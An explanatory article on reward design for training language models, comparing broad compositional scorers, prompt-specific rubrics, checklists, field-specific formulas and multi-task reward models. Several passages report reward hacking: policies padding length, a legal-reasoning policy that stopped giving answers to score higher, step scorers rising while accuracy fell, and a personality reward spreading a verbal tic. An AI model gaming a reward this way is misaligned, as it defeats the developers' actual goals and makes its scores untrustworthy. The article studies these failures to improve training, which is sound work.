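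One published example is a question about the history of the Mona Lisa. One answer correctly credits Leonardo da Vinci, while the other credits a "Gian Lorenzo da Sica" in the late 18th century and adds some invented background. For each of the five features whose values Go and colleagues give, the table shows the difference between GPT-3.5's ratings of the two answers, multiplied by the feature's fitted weight.

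| Feature | Weight | Correct answer | False answer | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 1.909 | 0.859 | 0.258 |
| Sufficient detail | 0.235 | 1.901 | 1.901 | 0.000 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 1.690 | 0.278 | 0.264 |
| Readability | 0.184 | 0.880 | 0.239 | 0.118 |
| Attention to context | 0.043 | 2.588 | −0.239 | 0.122 |

The gap is 0.76, so on these features alone the predicted probability that a person prefers the correct answer is about 0.68. The ranking is right, and a developer can see why. But GPT-3.5 rated the false answer slightly above average for factuality. It gave a much lower rating, −0.85, to a shorter false answer that credited the sculptor Bernini. Two examples are weak evidence, but if GPT-3.5 regularly rates elaborate false answers as more factual than simple ones, a policy could exploit that no matter how well the weights fit.

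Length is another possible weakness, because it has a positive weight of 0.101 and, unlike the ratings, no upper limit. A response ten standard deviations longer than average gains about 1.0 from length alone, more than the gap between the true and false answers above. A lower rating for excessive length would offset little of this, as that rating has a weight of only 0.016.

The weights also depend heavily on which model does the rating. When the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5-XL replaced GPT-3.5, the weight on helpfulness fell from 0.246 to 0.037, and the weight on readability fell from 0.184 to −0.120. Many of the features rise and fall together, so the regression can shift weight from one to another with little effect on its predictions for ordinary text. An optimiser may be able to change one of these features without changing the others, and a negative weight on readability would then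 reward it for writing less readable text.

### Tests against a single-score model

Go and colleagues compared two versions of their scorer with a standard reward model. One version used ratings from GPT-3.5 and the other used ratings from Flan-T5-XL. The standard reward model was Flan-T5-XL fine-tuned to output a single score. The researchers drew 20,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF and 20,000 from SHP, a collection of human-written replies to Reddit posts. A smaller Flan-T5 model generated the responses for best-of-n, up to 256 for each of 100 held-out prompts. They tested the GPT-3.5 version only up to n = 16 because of cost.

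One test of sensitivity to the training sample used two copies of each scorer, trained on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons. One copy chose the best of n responses, and the test measured how far the other copy's score for that response fell below the first's. This gap grew markedly with n for the standard model but stayed much smaller for the compositional scorers, even at n = 256. With smaller training sets, the compositional scorers became consistent from about 500 comparisons, which fits the statistical argument. However, agreement is only weak evidence of quality, since two copies of a program that counts words would also agree perfectly.

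Go and colleagues next selected responses with large reference models, trained on bigger and more varied preference datasets, and compared their scores with those of the models trained on 10,000 comparisons. The compositional scorers stayed closer to the reference as n grew. They treat this as evidence of better generalisation, which is reasonable for new responses to similar prompts. But they fitted and tested each scorer within one dataset, so they didn't test whether weights learned on chatbot conversations also work on Reddit replies.

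To measure over-optimisation, they used the gold-model design, with the reference models supplying the labels and the gold reward. They recorded how the average gold and proxy rewards changed as n increased. The table gives the rank correlation between these averages, where 1 means that the gold reward rose every time the proxy reward did. It also gives win rates from a separate test of scorers trained on the original human labels, in which Claude 2 compared the response the scorer rated highest out of 16 with one picked at random from the same 16.

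| Scorer | Rank correlation, HH-RLHF | Rank correlation, SHP | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional, GPT-3.5 | 0.997 | 0.981 | 0.810 | 0.672 |
| Compositional, Flan-T5-XL | 0.926 | 0.928 | 0.742 | 0.580 |
| Standard, Flan-T5-XL | 0.665 | 0.057 | 0.588 | 0.564 |

The fairest comparison is between the two Flan-T5-XL scorers, which share an underlying model and training data. On SHP, the standard model's proxy reward barely indicated whether further selection was improving the gold reward, while the compositional scorer's proxy reward remained a good indicator. The correlations for the GPT-3.5 version are weaker evidence than they look because they only cover selection up to n = 16, where over-optimisation has barely begun. Even a correlation near 1 does not measure how much the gold reward improved.

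The compositional scorers have clearly higher win rates on HH-RLHF. On SHP, the two Flan-T5-XL scorers differ by 0.016, well within the standard errors of about 0.04, and the GPT-3.5 figures come from a single trial. Claude judged the responses, with no human raters, and its instructions gave the compositional scorers some advantage because it was told to rate helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, which are all on the compositional scorer's list.

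The standard model was a fairly weak baseline because it had to learn about quality from only 10,000 comparisons. The reference model for HH-RLHF, a single-score model trained on much more data, reached a win rate of 0.829, slightly above the best compositional scorer. The reference model for SHP reached 0.619, below the GPT-3.5 version of the compositional scorer but above the Flan-T5-XL version. The results therefore favour broad qualities over learning from scratch with little data. They don't show whether broad criteria work better than task-specific ones, because Go and colleagues did not test a reward fitted to a particular task or prompt.

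### Does splitting quality into parts matter?

Much of the advantage may come from asking a language model for its opinion, regardless of which qualities it rates. When Go and colleagues kept only the helpfulness rating from Flan-T5-XL, the win rate on HH-RLHF was 0.707, compared with 0.588 for the standard model and 0.742 for the full scorer. The single rating therefore gave about three quarters of the full scorer's improvement. Six features did slightly better than fourteen, at 0.754, though the differences are about the size of the standard errors.

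Like factuality, helpfulness applies to any response, but judging it requires understanding what the prompt asked for. A scorer that relies on these ratings uses the same criteria for every response, though the ratings themselves depend on the specific prompt. Its success therefore gives little reason to expect that simple hand-written rewards for length or relevance will also succeed.

A much newer experiment separates the effect of the ratings from the effect of splitting them. In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had two strong models rate 20,000 responses for accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to context. They trained Qwen3 models as ordinary reward models on 95,000 preference pairs. They then froze each model and trained five small linear probes on its internal activity, one to predict each rating. The reward is the average of the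 five predictions.

The five probes raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 61.3% to 66.0% with a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 62.5% to 68.1% with an 8-billion-parameter one. But a single probe trained to predict the average of the five ratings reached 65.9% and 67.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from the extra ratings, and predicting each rating separately added only 0.2 and 1.1 percentage points.

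Separate scores help a developer find out why a response did well or badly. When the researchers made responses less clear, the clarity score fell by 0.93 points, more than any other. But the compliance score also fell, by 0.86, so the five scores are far from independent. These tests cover only ranking, and no policy was trained against the reward.

### Finding the qualities automatically

A list of qualities written by researchers may leave out something important, so several teams have tried to derive one from data instead. In *Dataset Featurization*, Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o propose features that distinguish one text from others, such as whether it implies a misunderstanding. They merged near-duplicates, then added features one at a time, each time choosing the one that most helped a smaller language model predict the original texts. They did this for 1,000 preferred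 responses from each of HH-RLHF and SHP, then had GPT-4 rate responses on the chosen features and fitted the weights by regression, as before.

The table compares the results with the 14 hand-written features. Accuracy is measured on held-out data, and the win rate is again how often GPT-4 Turbo prefers a selected response to a random one.

| Features | Accuracy, HH-RLHF | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Accuracy, SHP | Win rate, SHP |
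|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 hand-written | 68.9% | 81% | 65.9% | 56.2% |
| 5 automatic | 63.6% | 83% | 61.9% | 65.1% |
| 14 automatic | 65.5% | 82% | 65.8% | 68.5% |
| 50 automatic | 68.1% | 80% | 67.9% | 55% |

More features gave higher accuracy on both datasets but did not produce better selections. On SHP, the 50-feature scorer was the most accurate and had the lowest win rate. Copies of the five-feature scorer trained on separate halves of the SHP data also agreed with each other more than copies of the other scorers did. Bravansky and colleagues suggest that SHP's preferences are noisy and that extra features let the regression fit the noise. This comparison is probably the most direct support for the few-weights argument, because the number of features changes while the method of finding them stays the same.

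The win rates on SHP look unstable, though. The same 14 hand-written features scored 67.2% in the original study and 56.2% here, where different models did the rating and judging. The researchers also extracted the automatically discovered features separately from each dataset and dropped some that were too generic to distinguish between responses. Automatic discovery can therefore favour qualities that matter in one dataset over those that matter everywhere.

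Features can also come from inside the reward model. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) use a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as features, only a few of which are active at once. A final layer combines these features into a score. *AutoRule* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) instead extracts written rules from a model's reasoning about preference data. A judge model then checks whether a response follows each rule, and its yes-or-no answers are used as a reward in reinforcement learning. Wang and Xiong argue that yes-or-no checks leave less room for reward hacking than a continuous score.

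### Reinforcement learning on broad qualities

Best-of-n is a less demanding test of a reward than reinforcement learning. Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, used reinforcement learning with a separate preference model for each of about a dozen principles, including factuality, relevance, repetitiveness and conciseness. GPT-3.5 Turbo supplied the comparisons for each principle. Williams used a formula to combine the models' scores into one reward for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

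Crowdworkers talked with two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, one trained on separate principles and one trained with a single preference model, and preferred the first by a large margin. GPT-4 Turbo also favoured training on separate principles for every policy tested, though less strongly for larger policies. A Llama 2 policy trained with preference models built on the far smaller GPT-2-medium did about as well as one trained with a single Llama-sized preference model.

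Williams combined the scores in several ways, including a weighted sum, the median and the lowest score, but the differences were indistinguishable from noise, at least for the small GPT-2-medium policy used in that comparison. In theory the choice should matter, because a weighted sum lets a policy make up for poor factuality with extra detail, whereas taking the lowest score does not. The regression gave its only negative weight to the model for avoiding sycophancy, meaning that people had preferred the more sycophantic responses. Because the scores are separate, a developer could set that weight to zero without collecting new data. The experiments compare finished policies and don't track a gold reward during training, so they show better results but not whether over-optimisation came later.

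Xie and colleagues used their fixed list of criteria to label preference pairs, then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on them with DPO. Correcting for style and length raised the policy's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 54.2% to 57.0%. For a policy trained on labels from Skywork, a conventional reward model, the win rate fell from 55.1% to 50.3%. This suggests that the explicit criteria rewarded padding less, though the Skywork figures come from an earlier paper, not a matched run.

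A reward for a single quality can also remain reliable during reinforcement learning. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes training a model with rewards from a probe that detects made-up claims from a model's internal activity, which cut hallucinations by 58%. Afterwards, the probe identified good corrections as reliably from the trained policy's activity as from the original model's, so the policy had apparently not learned to fool it. It may have helped that the probe ran on the original model's activity during training, which the policy could influence only through the text it wrote.

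Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing over-optimisation directly, in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. They trained 2-billion-parameter reward models on one collection of preferences and optimised policies on prompts from another, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model scored the results. One reward averaged an ordinary preference score with the score from a separate model trained on human ratings of qualities such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. Under PPO, the gold reward rose steadily along with this combined reward. In best-of-n, however, the combined reward did worse than the ordinary preference score alone.

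Zhang and colleagues blame the model that rates qualities, which they say is weak because detailed ratings are scarcer than simple preferences. In a related test with 40,000 preference pairs and 20,000 rated responses, such a model scored 55.8% on the benchmark RewardBench, against 64.2% for an ordinary reward model. They propose training one network with one output for preferences and another for quality ratings. The preference output then scored 71.0%, and in the over-optimisation tests, optimising against the joint model gave the highest gold rewards under both PPO and best-of-n. The ratings in those tests covered only responses already in the preference data, so the improvement did not come from extra text.

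Using the preference output alone as the reward worked about as well as averaging it with the quality ratings, so in these experiments the broad qualities were useful mainly for training the reward model.

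## The case for fitting the reward to the task or the prompt

People who want to fit the reward to the task think it should mainly measure what makes a response good at that particular task. A good answer to a medical question names the right test or dose, a good proof has no gaps, and a good story may leave a great deal unexplained on purpose. A score for relevance, detail and readability covers the qualities all three share but leaves out the ones that decide whether each is good.

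Training can lose any quality that the reward score leaves out, because optimisation does nothing to preserve it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe every reward as a lossy compression of what people want, so very different responses can receive the same score. In their example, a flawed scorer gives a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. If the fabricated argument is easier to produce, training will favour it.

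The argument for task-specific rewards is strongest where scored and unscored qualities compete, as an invented example shows. Suppose a response of fixed length devotes a fraction a of its space to polish, which the reward scores, and the rest to substance, which it does not. Let true quality be √a + √(1 − a) and the proxy reward be √a. An even split gives a quality of 1.41 and a proxy reward of 0.71. Optimising the proxy reward pushes a to 1, which raises the proxy reward to 1 but lowers quality to 1. If the response could be any length, the policy could add polish without cutting substance, and quality would rise.

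People who favour broad qualities can reply that a capable judge works out what "factual" and "helpful" require for each prompt, as the language models that rated responses for Go and colleagues had to. The disagreement is then about whether writing out the requirements for each prompt works better than leaving them to the judge.

### From a written rubric to a reward

A developer can fit a reward to a field such as law, to a type of query, or to a single prompt. Rubric rewards are usually fitted to a single prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a strong language model reads a question and a reference answer before training and writes 7 to 20 criteria for judging responses to that question. It labels each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake to avoid). The researchers give these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8.

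During training, a judge model checks the policy's response against each criterion separately and returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. With c_j for the verdict on criterion j and w_j for its weight, the reward is

r(x, y) = Σ w_j c_j(x, y) / Σ w_j.

The result lies between 0 and 1. Pitfalls are worded so that avoiding the mistake counts as a yes.

One example question is which scan is most sensitive for a stone in the ureter, the tube between kidney and bladder. The first three criteria below are adapted from examples by Gunjal and colleagues, while the pitfall and both responses are invented. Response A only names the right scan. Response B wrongly names ultrasound but adds a correct remark about CT.

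| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential: names non-contrast helical CT as the most sensitive scan | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Important: explains that this scan detects stones of varying size and composition | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Optional: is concise | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Pitfall: avoids recommending an injection of contrast dye | 0.8 | Yes | Yes |

The weights add up to 2.8. Response A scores 2.1 / 2.8 = 0.75 and response B scores 1.8 / 2.8 = 0.64, so the correct answer is only slightly ahead. One more important criterion that only B met would reverse the order, with A at 0.60 and B at 0.71. Policies can exploit this trade-off. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on weighted sums raised a medical rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1 while a separate score for appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

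Gunjal and colleagues also tried a version without the sum, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response a single rating from 1 to 10. The judge can then give a response with a wrong diagnosis a low rating even if it meets the other criteria, but a developer can no longer see which criteria produced the rating.

The weighted sum also covers tasks with checkable answers. If the rubric's only criterion is that the response matches the known answer, the sum becomes the usual right-or-wrong reward for mathematics and code. Some developers combine this reward with a broader rubric. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise spurious reasoning steps in mathematics, which a check on the final answer would miss.

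Scores from different rubrics are not comparable, just as Bradley–Terry scores for different prompts are not, but this matters less than one might expect. Gunjal and colleagues trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to the same prompt (16 in their case) and computes for each one

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Responses with a positive A_i become more likely and the others less likely. Only differences between responses to the same prompt affect training. Dividing by the total weight makes no difference under GRPO either, because it rescales the reward of every response in the group equally.

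A rubric written for one prompt can't be used to score responses to another, though. Generalisation to new prompts depends on the model that writes the rubrics and on how far the policy applies what it learned from the old prompts.

### Specific criteria against a generic list

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B policies on about 20,000 medical questions and 20,000 science questions. In one condition they replaced the prompt-specific rubrics with the same four broad criteria for every prompt: the response is correct, answers every essential part of the question, is concise, and meets the user's practical needs. The comparison is therefore directly relevant to the disagreement over whether to fit the reward to the prompt.

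The table gives scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The ranges cover rubrics written by two OpenAI models, o3-mini and GPT-4o.

| Reward during training | HealthBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating, no rubric | 24.9% | 34.1% |
| Four generic criteria, summed | 24.7% | 34.9% |
| Prompt-specific criteria, weighted sum | 25.6–29.8% | 30.3–33.3% |
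| Prompt-specific criteria, single rating | 31.1–31.9% | 36.6–38.6% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.6% | 37.8% |

The science results vary too much between test runs to support a ranking, with standard deviations of up to 5 points. In medicine, specific criteria beat generic ones by 1 to 5 points when their scores were summed to give the reward. Using a single overall rating as the reward did better still, about as well as using a judge that compared each response with a reference answer.

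A second experiment gives a cleaner contrast because only the rubric changed. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, and the judge gave a single rating in every condition. The generic list led to a score of 29.0%, compared with 37.2% for the full prompt-specific rubrics. Keeping only the essential criteria gave 35.6%. The score did not fall when the researchers removed the weights (37.6%) or the pitfalls (38.4%).

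The eight-point gap is large, but not all of it comes from making the criteria specific. The model that wrote the rubrics had the reference answers, so its criteria contained medical facts that the generic list lacked. In other runs on the same data, rubrics written with reference answers gave 35.9%, and rubrics written without them gave 32.0%. A judge with no rubric gave 23.9%, or 31.7% if it could read the reference answer. The generic list gave 29.0%, so specific criteria on their own seem to be worth about 3 points, and reference answers seem to account for much of the rest. This split is rough because the figures come from separate runs.

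HealthBench also favours policies trained to satisfy prompt-specific criteria, because it grades each response on criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation.

Reference answers help to explain how rubrics work. To apply a generic criterion such as "contains correct information", the judge must already know which scan is the right one. A specific rubric states the fact, so the judge only has to look for it. Weak judges should therefore benefit most, and the weakest one did. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, adding rubrics raised the trained policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7%. Gains were otherwise irregular, at less than 1 point for judges of 14 and 32 billion parameters and 2.6 points for GPT-4o-mini.

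The weights seem to matter much less than the wording of the criteria. *RUBAS* (2026), which uses rubrics to train safer AI agents, compared weights generated for each task with one fixed set. The fixed weights gave slightly safer behaviour for all three models tested, by 0.1 to 3.0 points, with little loss of usefulness.

Later results make the advantage of specific criteria look less certain. In *ARES*, Li, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue that a rubric fixed for a whole task cannot specify what matters most in each question. They had a model turn web documents into about 100,000 questions, each with a reference answer and around 11 weighted criteria. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained with these rubrics averaged 52.7% on seven benchmarks, compared with 49.7% for one trained to imitate the reference answers. With the same data and training, question-specific rubrics did better on average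 than a general one. But the general rubric did better on WritingBench and on HealthBench, where Gunjal and colleagues had found the opposite.

Neither study establishes whether prompt-specific rewards are less prone to over-optimisation. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that discrete, readable criteria may be harder to exploit than an opaque score, but they did not run controlled tests of reward hacking.

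### Checklists for ordinary requests

Unlike many medical and science questions, most requests to a chatbot have no right answer that a rubric can state, but they often contain requirements, such as a language, a format or a topic to cover. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan et al., 2025) turns these requirements into a reward.

They took 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For each one, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model read several responses of varying quality and wrote a checklist of the ways a response could fail, giving each item a weight from 0 to 100. The checklist for a request to translate a sentence into Spanish had two items: whether the text is in Spanish, and whether the translation is accurate and complete.

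The same 72-billion-parameter model then scored two responses from the policy on every item, from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 scores to reduce noise. If a short program could check an item exactly, such as whether a required word appears, they averaged the program's result with the model's score. The response with the higher weighted average became the preferred one. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them with DPO.

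For comparison, they trained the same policy on the same instructions with labels from four other sources. Two were ordinary reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. The other two used the 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist, either to give one overall score or to rate four fixed qualities (instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty). The first three benchmarks in the table measure how well a policy follows explicit constraints. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use more general requests, with win rates corrected for style in Arena-Hard and for length in AlpacaEval.

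| Source of labels | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 75.0 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Checklists | 77.3 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 48.4 | 37.1 |
| One overall score | 73.0 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Four fixed qualities | 71.5 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 47.9 | 38.7 |
| Skywork | 75.8 | 82.0 | 79.4 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 73.8 | 83.5 | 81.2 | 46.4 | 38.1 |

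Checklists were the only source of labels that improved the policy on all five benchmarks, and they gave the best results on the three that test constraints. The IFEval gain depends on lenient marking, since the score rose only from 72.5 to 72.6 under strict marking. Skywork did better than checklists on general requests, and the four fixed qualities also did better on AlpacaEval. Checklists seem to help most when the prompt states its requirements explicitly, as one would expect, since their criteria are drawn from the prompt.

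The comparison with one overall score is the most informative because both methods used the same judge, number of samples, instructions and training algorithm. Checklists were ahead by 2.9 to 8.0 points on every benchmark. They also had the checking programs, but these explain only part of the lead. On a stricter FollowBench measure, how often a response meets every constraint, checklists scored 75.3 with the programs and 73.8 without them, compared with 70.3 for the overall score. Neither method used reference answers, and the same model wrote the checklists and judged the responses. This is better evidence that specific criteria help in their own right than the medical results are.

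For the translation request, the judge's overall score was 100 for both a correct Spanish sentence and a garbled mixture of several languages. With the checklist, the same judge gave the correct sentence 95.2 and the garbled one 0. The checking program passed both, so it would have been a poor reward by itself.

How the model wrote the checklist also mattered. When it had only the instruction, without the sample responses, it tended to repeat the instruction. Training on those checklists gave 74.3 on IFEval, slightly below the starting policy. Lists of likely failures gave the judge information that the instruction did not contain.

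The Skywork labels probably didn't teach the policy to pad its answers. Style correction lowers the Skywork policy's win rate on Arena-Hard, which suggested padding when considered together with the results of Xie and colleagues, but it lowers the starting policy's win rate even more, from 51.3% to 42.8%.

Viswanathan and colleagues combined specific criteria with a broad one. In early experiments, the trained models sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer, so the researchers added the same criterion to every checklist and gave it the maximum weight. It required the response to address the request directly, without off-topic material, and to suit the request's tone. The method's success is therefore not evidence for dropping broad qualities altogether.

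### A reward built for one field

A reward designed for one field can still omit what matters in that field. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a benchmark of legal reasoning. Their reward was a hand-written formula, not a learned model. It counted citations, legal terms and words, measured each count in standard deviations from the original model's average, capped it at three, and added the results with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. The reward did not depend on whether the answer was correct, or even on whether the response contained an answer.

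The table shows the results on 320 questions that were not used in training.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with a usable answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Accuracy when there was an answer | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

Overall accuracy is the share of responses with an answer multiplied by the accuracy of those answers. After training, this is 0.109 × 0.657, or 0.072, so missing answers account for the entire fall. The 65.7% comes from about 35 answers, too few to show whether the model's legal reasoning had changed.

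The answers probably disappeared because the prompt told the model to put its answer on the last line, and responses were cut off before they reached it. Responses could be at most 256 tokens long, but the formula gave 0.3 points for roughly every 67 extra words, up to about 308 words, which is more than 256 tokens can hold. Responses therefore grew until they hit the limit. Sahoo and Shenk note that the policy may also have learned to avoid committing to an answer, and that testing it with a higher limit would separate the two explanations. Either way, the scored quality improved at the expense of the unscored one, as in the example of polish and substance, although the size of the effect is uncertain with only one model and one training run.

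This counts against the idea that a reward is safer simply because it was designed for one field, but much less against prompt-specific rubrics. The formula was fitted to legal vocabulary rather than to the questions, and one of its three parts was length, which is not specific to law. A rubric written for each question could have included the correct answer as an essential criterion.

The correctness criterion would also have needed a large enough weight. Sahoo and Shenk calculate that a bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1 under their formula, while responses in the second half of training averaged about 1.0. A short correct answer would have needed a bonus of more than roughly 2 points to compete with a long response that contained no answer.

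Learned reward models for a single field can fail just as badly. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained policies on competition mathematics with step-by-step scorers as the only reward. The reward rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%.

### A narrow reward with wide effects

Mistakes in a reward fitted to one kind of prompt may not stay confined to that kind of prompt. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces an odd verbal habit in several generations of the company's models to a reward for one optional personality.

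Users complained that GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, was oddly overfamiliar. When OpenAI checked for verbal tics, it found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. Most of the uses were metaphors, and the company did not find the numbers alarming. Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found them concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy", in which the model was instructed to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world.

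The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions explained part of this, but OpenAI suspected that training had amplified it. The company used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the responses with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

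OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. It then tracked how often the words appeared during training with and without those instructions. As mentions rose with the instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them, though the words remained much rarer without them. To take invented figures, mentions might have tripled from 3 to 9 per hundred responses with the instructions and from 3 to 9 per ten thousand without them.

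A developer can choose the prompts on which a reward scores responses, but has far less control over how training on that reward changes responses to other prompts. The same network answers every prompt, and each update changes weights that other prompts also use, so what the policy learns can affect a much wider set of prompts than those scored.

Reusing the model's output can spread a habit further. OpenAI describes a loop in which training rewards a playful style, some of the rewarded responses contain a tic, and the tic becomes more common in the model's output. Some of that output then becomes training data for supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate examples, which makes the tic more common still. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with a surplus of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs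 were legitimate.)

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. That model never had a Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

The account is a developer's investigation of its own product, not a controlled experiment. It doesn't show how much of the spread came directly from reinforcement learning and how much from recycled data. The habit was mostly harmless, but the mechanism doesn't depend on that, and a habit of confidently making things up could presumably spread in the same way.

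Gains from training on rubrics can also carry over to tasks that are rare in the training data. Only about 2.5% of the questions in Li and colleagues' dataset involved mathematics or coding, yet their rubric-trained policy beat the one trained to imitate reference answers by 1.3 to 3.7 points on all three mathematics and coding benchmarks. Such transfer is part of the appeal of training on specific criteria, since nobody can write a rubric for every future prompt.

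Testing a policy only on the prompts that a specialised reward covers would miss both effects. Even broader testing may not be enough, because the goblins did not show up as a falling benchmark score or a spike in a training metric, and OpenAI started investigating because users complained.

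## The case for one reward model trained on many tasks

A rubric usually covers one prompt, and a developer who builds a reward for law has to start again for medicine. Training one reward model on preferences from many tasks would avoid that work, and nobody would have to specify in advance which qualities matter.

Some patterns predict preferences on one task only by accident, as the number of citations might in legal answers. These patterns usually fail on other tasks, so a reward model trained on many tasks is less likely to rely on them. It should also have to score fewer responses unlike those in its training data, and Gao and colleagues suspect that such responses cause most over-optimisation.

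But training on many tasks doesn't remove a shortcut that works on all of them. If labellers prefer longer answers on every task, adding tasks only makes length look like a more reliable sign of quality. Adding tasks can also dilute the data. Under the bound that Aouad and colleagues derived, a large pool of data from unrelated tasks may be no more useful than a small pool from the right task.

### One scorer for several agent tasks

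*AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared one general reward model directly with several specialised ones. The tasks are for agents, which are language models that act step by step in an environment such as a simulated web shop. At the end, the environment returns a score for how much of the task the agent completed. The researchers trained on three tasks and kept six others for testing.

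The labels came from the environments, not from human preferences. An agent with 8 billion parameters explored many branching sequences of actions for each instruction. The value of a situation was roughly the average final reward of the attempts that passed through it. A reward model of the same size then learned to predict these values.

The policy was Llama 3 8B, which had no training on any of these tasks. The reward model guided it in two ways. In best-of-5, the reward model picked the highest-scoring of five complete attempts. In beam search, the reward model scored unfinished attempts after every step, and the policy continued only from the best five. The table compares both methods with a single attempt in which the policy always chose its most probable next token.

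| Task | Used to train the reward model | Single attempt | Best-of-5 | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webshop (online shopping) | Yes | 57.8 | 62.4 | 64.4 |
| Alfworld (household chores) | Yes | 51.1 | 67.7 | 72.4 |
| Sciworld (science experiments) | Yes | 48.5 | 50.1 | 51.7 |
| Babyai (acting in a simulated space) | No | 52.1 | 70.6 | 71.2 |
| Jericho (text game) | No | 22.5 | 30.0 | 29.1 |
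| Pddl (text game) | No | 37.7 | 33.3 | 41.4 |
| Maze (text game) | No | 52.0 | 80.0 | 72.0 |
| ToolQuery (looking things up) | No | 76.1 | 82.1 | 79.3 |
| ToolOperation (using to-do lists and spreadsheets) | No | 41.6 | 43.9 | 40.6 |
| Average, weighted by test size | | 52.7 | 61.5 | 63.3 |

Best-of-5 improved five of the six unfamiliar tasks. Some of the tests are tiny, and the 28-point gain on Maze is only seven more mazes out of 25. The loss on Pddl may come from the sampling, because five random attempts can all be worse than one careful attempt, but Pddl scores rose steadily as the reward model chose from more candidates.

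The researchers also trained a separate reward model on each of the three training tasks. The general model did better than these specialists on most of the nine tasks. It probably also had more data, which may explain part of its advantage over them. Webshop supplied 8,488 training instructions, Alfworld 2,491 and Sciworld 1,113, and the general model could learn from all of them. More data clearly helped, since the general model averaged only 57.6 when it trained on about 4,000 situations. The Alfworld specialist was the weakest, perhaps because its labels recorded only success or failure, not partial progress.

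In a pilot experiment, even a reward model trained on one task usually improved results on the others, whereas fine-tuning the policy on one task made it worse at the rest.

Training on several tasks did not make the reward model reliable for every policy. Its training data contained only attempts by a Llama model. When it chose among attempts by Qwen2.5-14B, the average score rose from 52.1 to 59.3, but the ToolQuery score fell from 80.0 to 48.3. All these results measure gains from selecting among attempts, with the environment's own reward as the true score. Xia and colleagues did not train a policy against the reward model.

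### Fifteen million forum votes

A much larger experiment used votes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) paired answers to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as preferred. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs, then measured the Bradley–Terry loss on other preference data.

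For models of every size, more data steadily reduced the loss on pairs in which one response was well written but wrong, incomplete or off topic. On questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, only the 72-billion-parameter model improved consistently. The smallest model did not improve on any of these tests, and the 7-billion-parameter model got worse on some of the harder ones.

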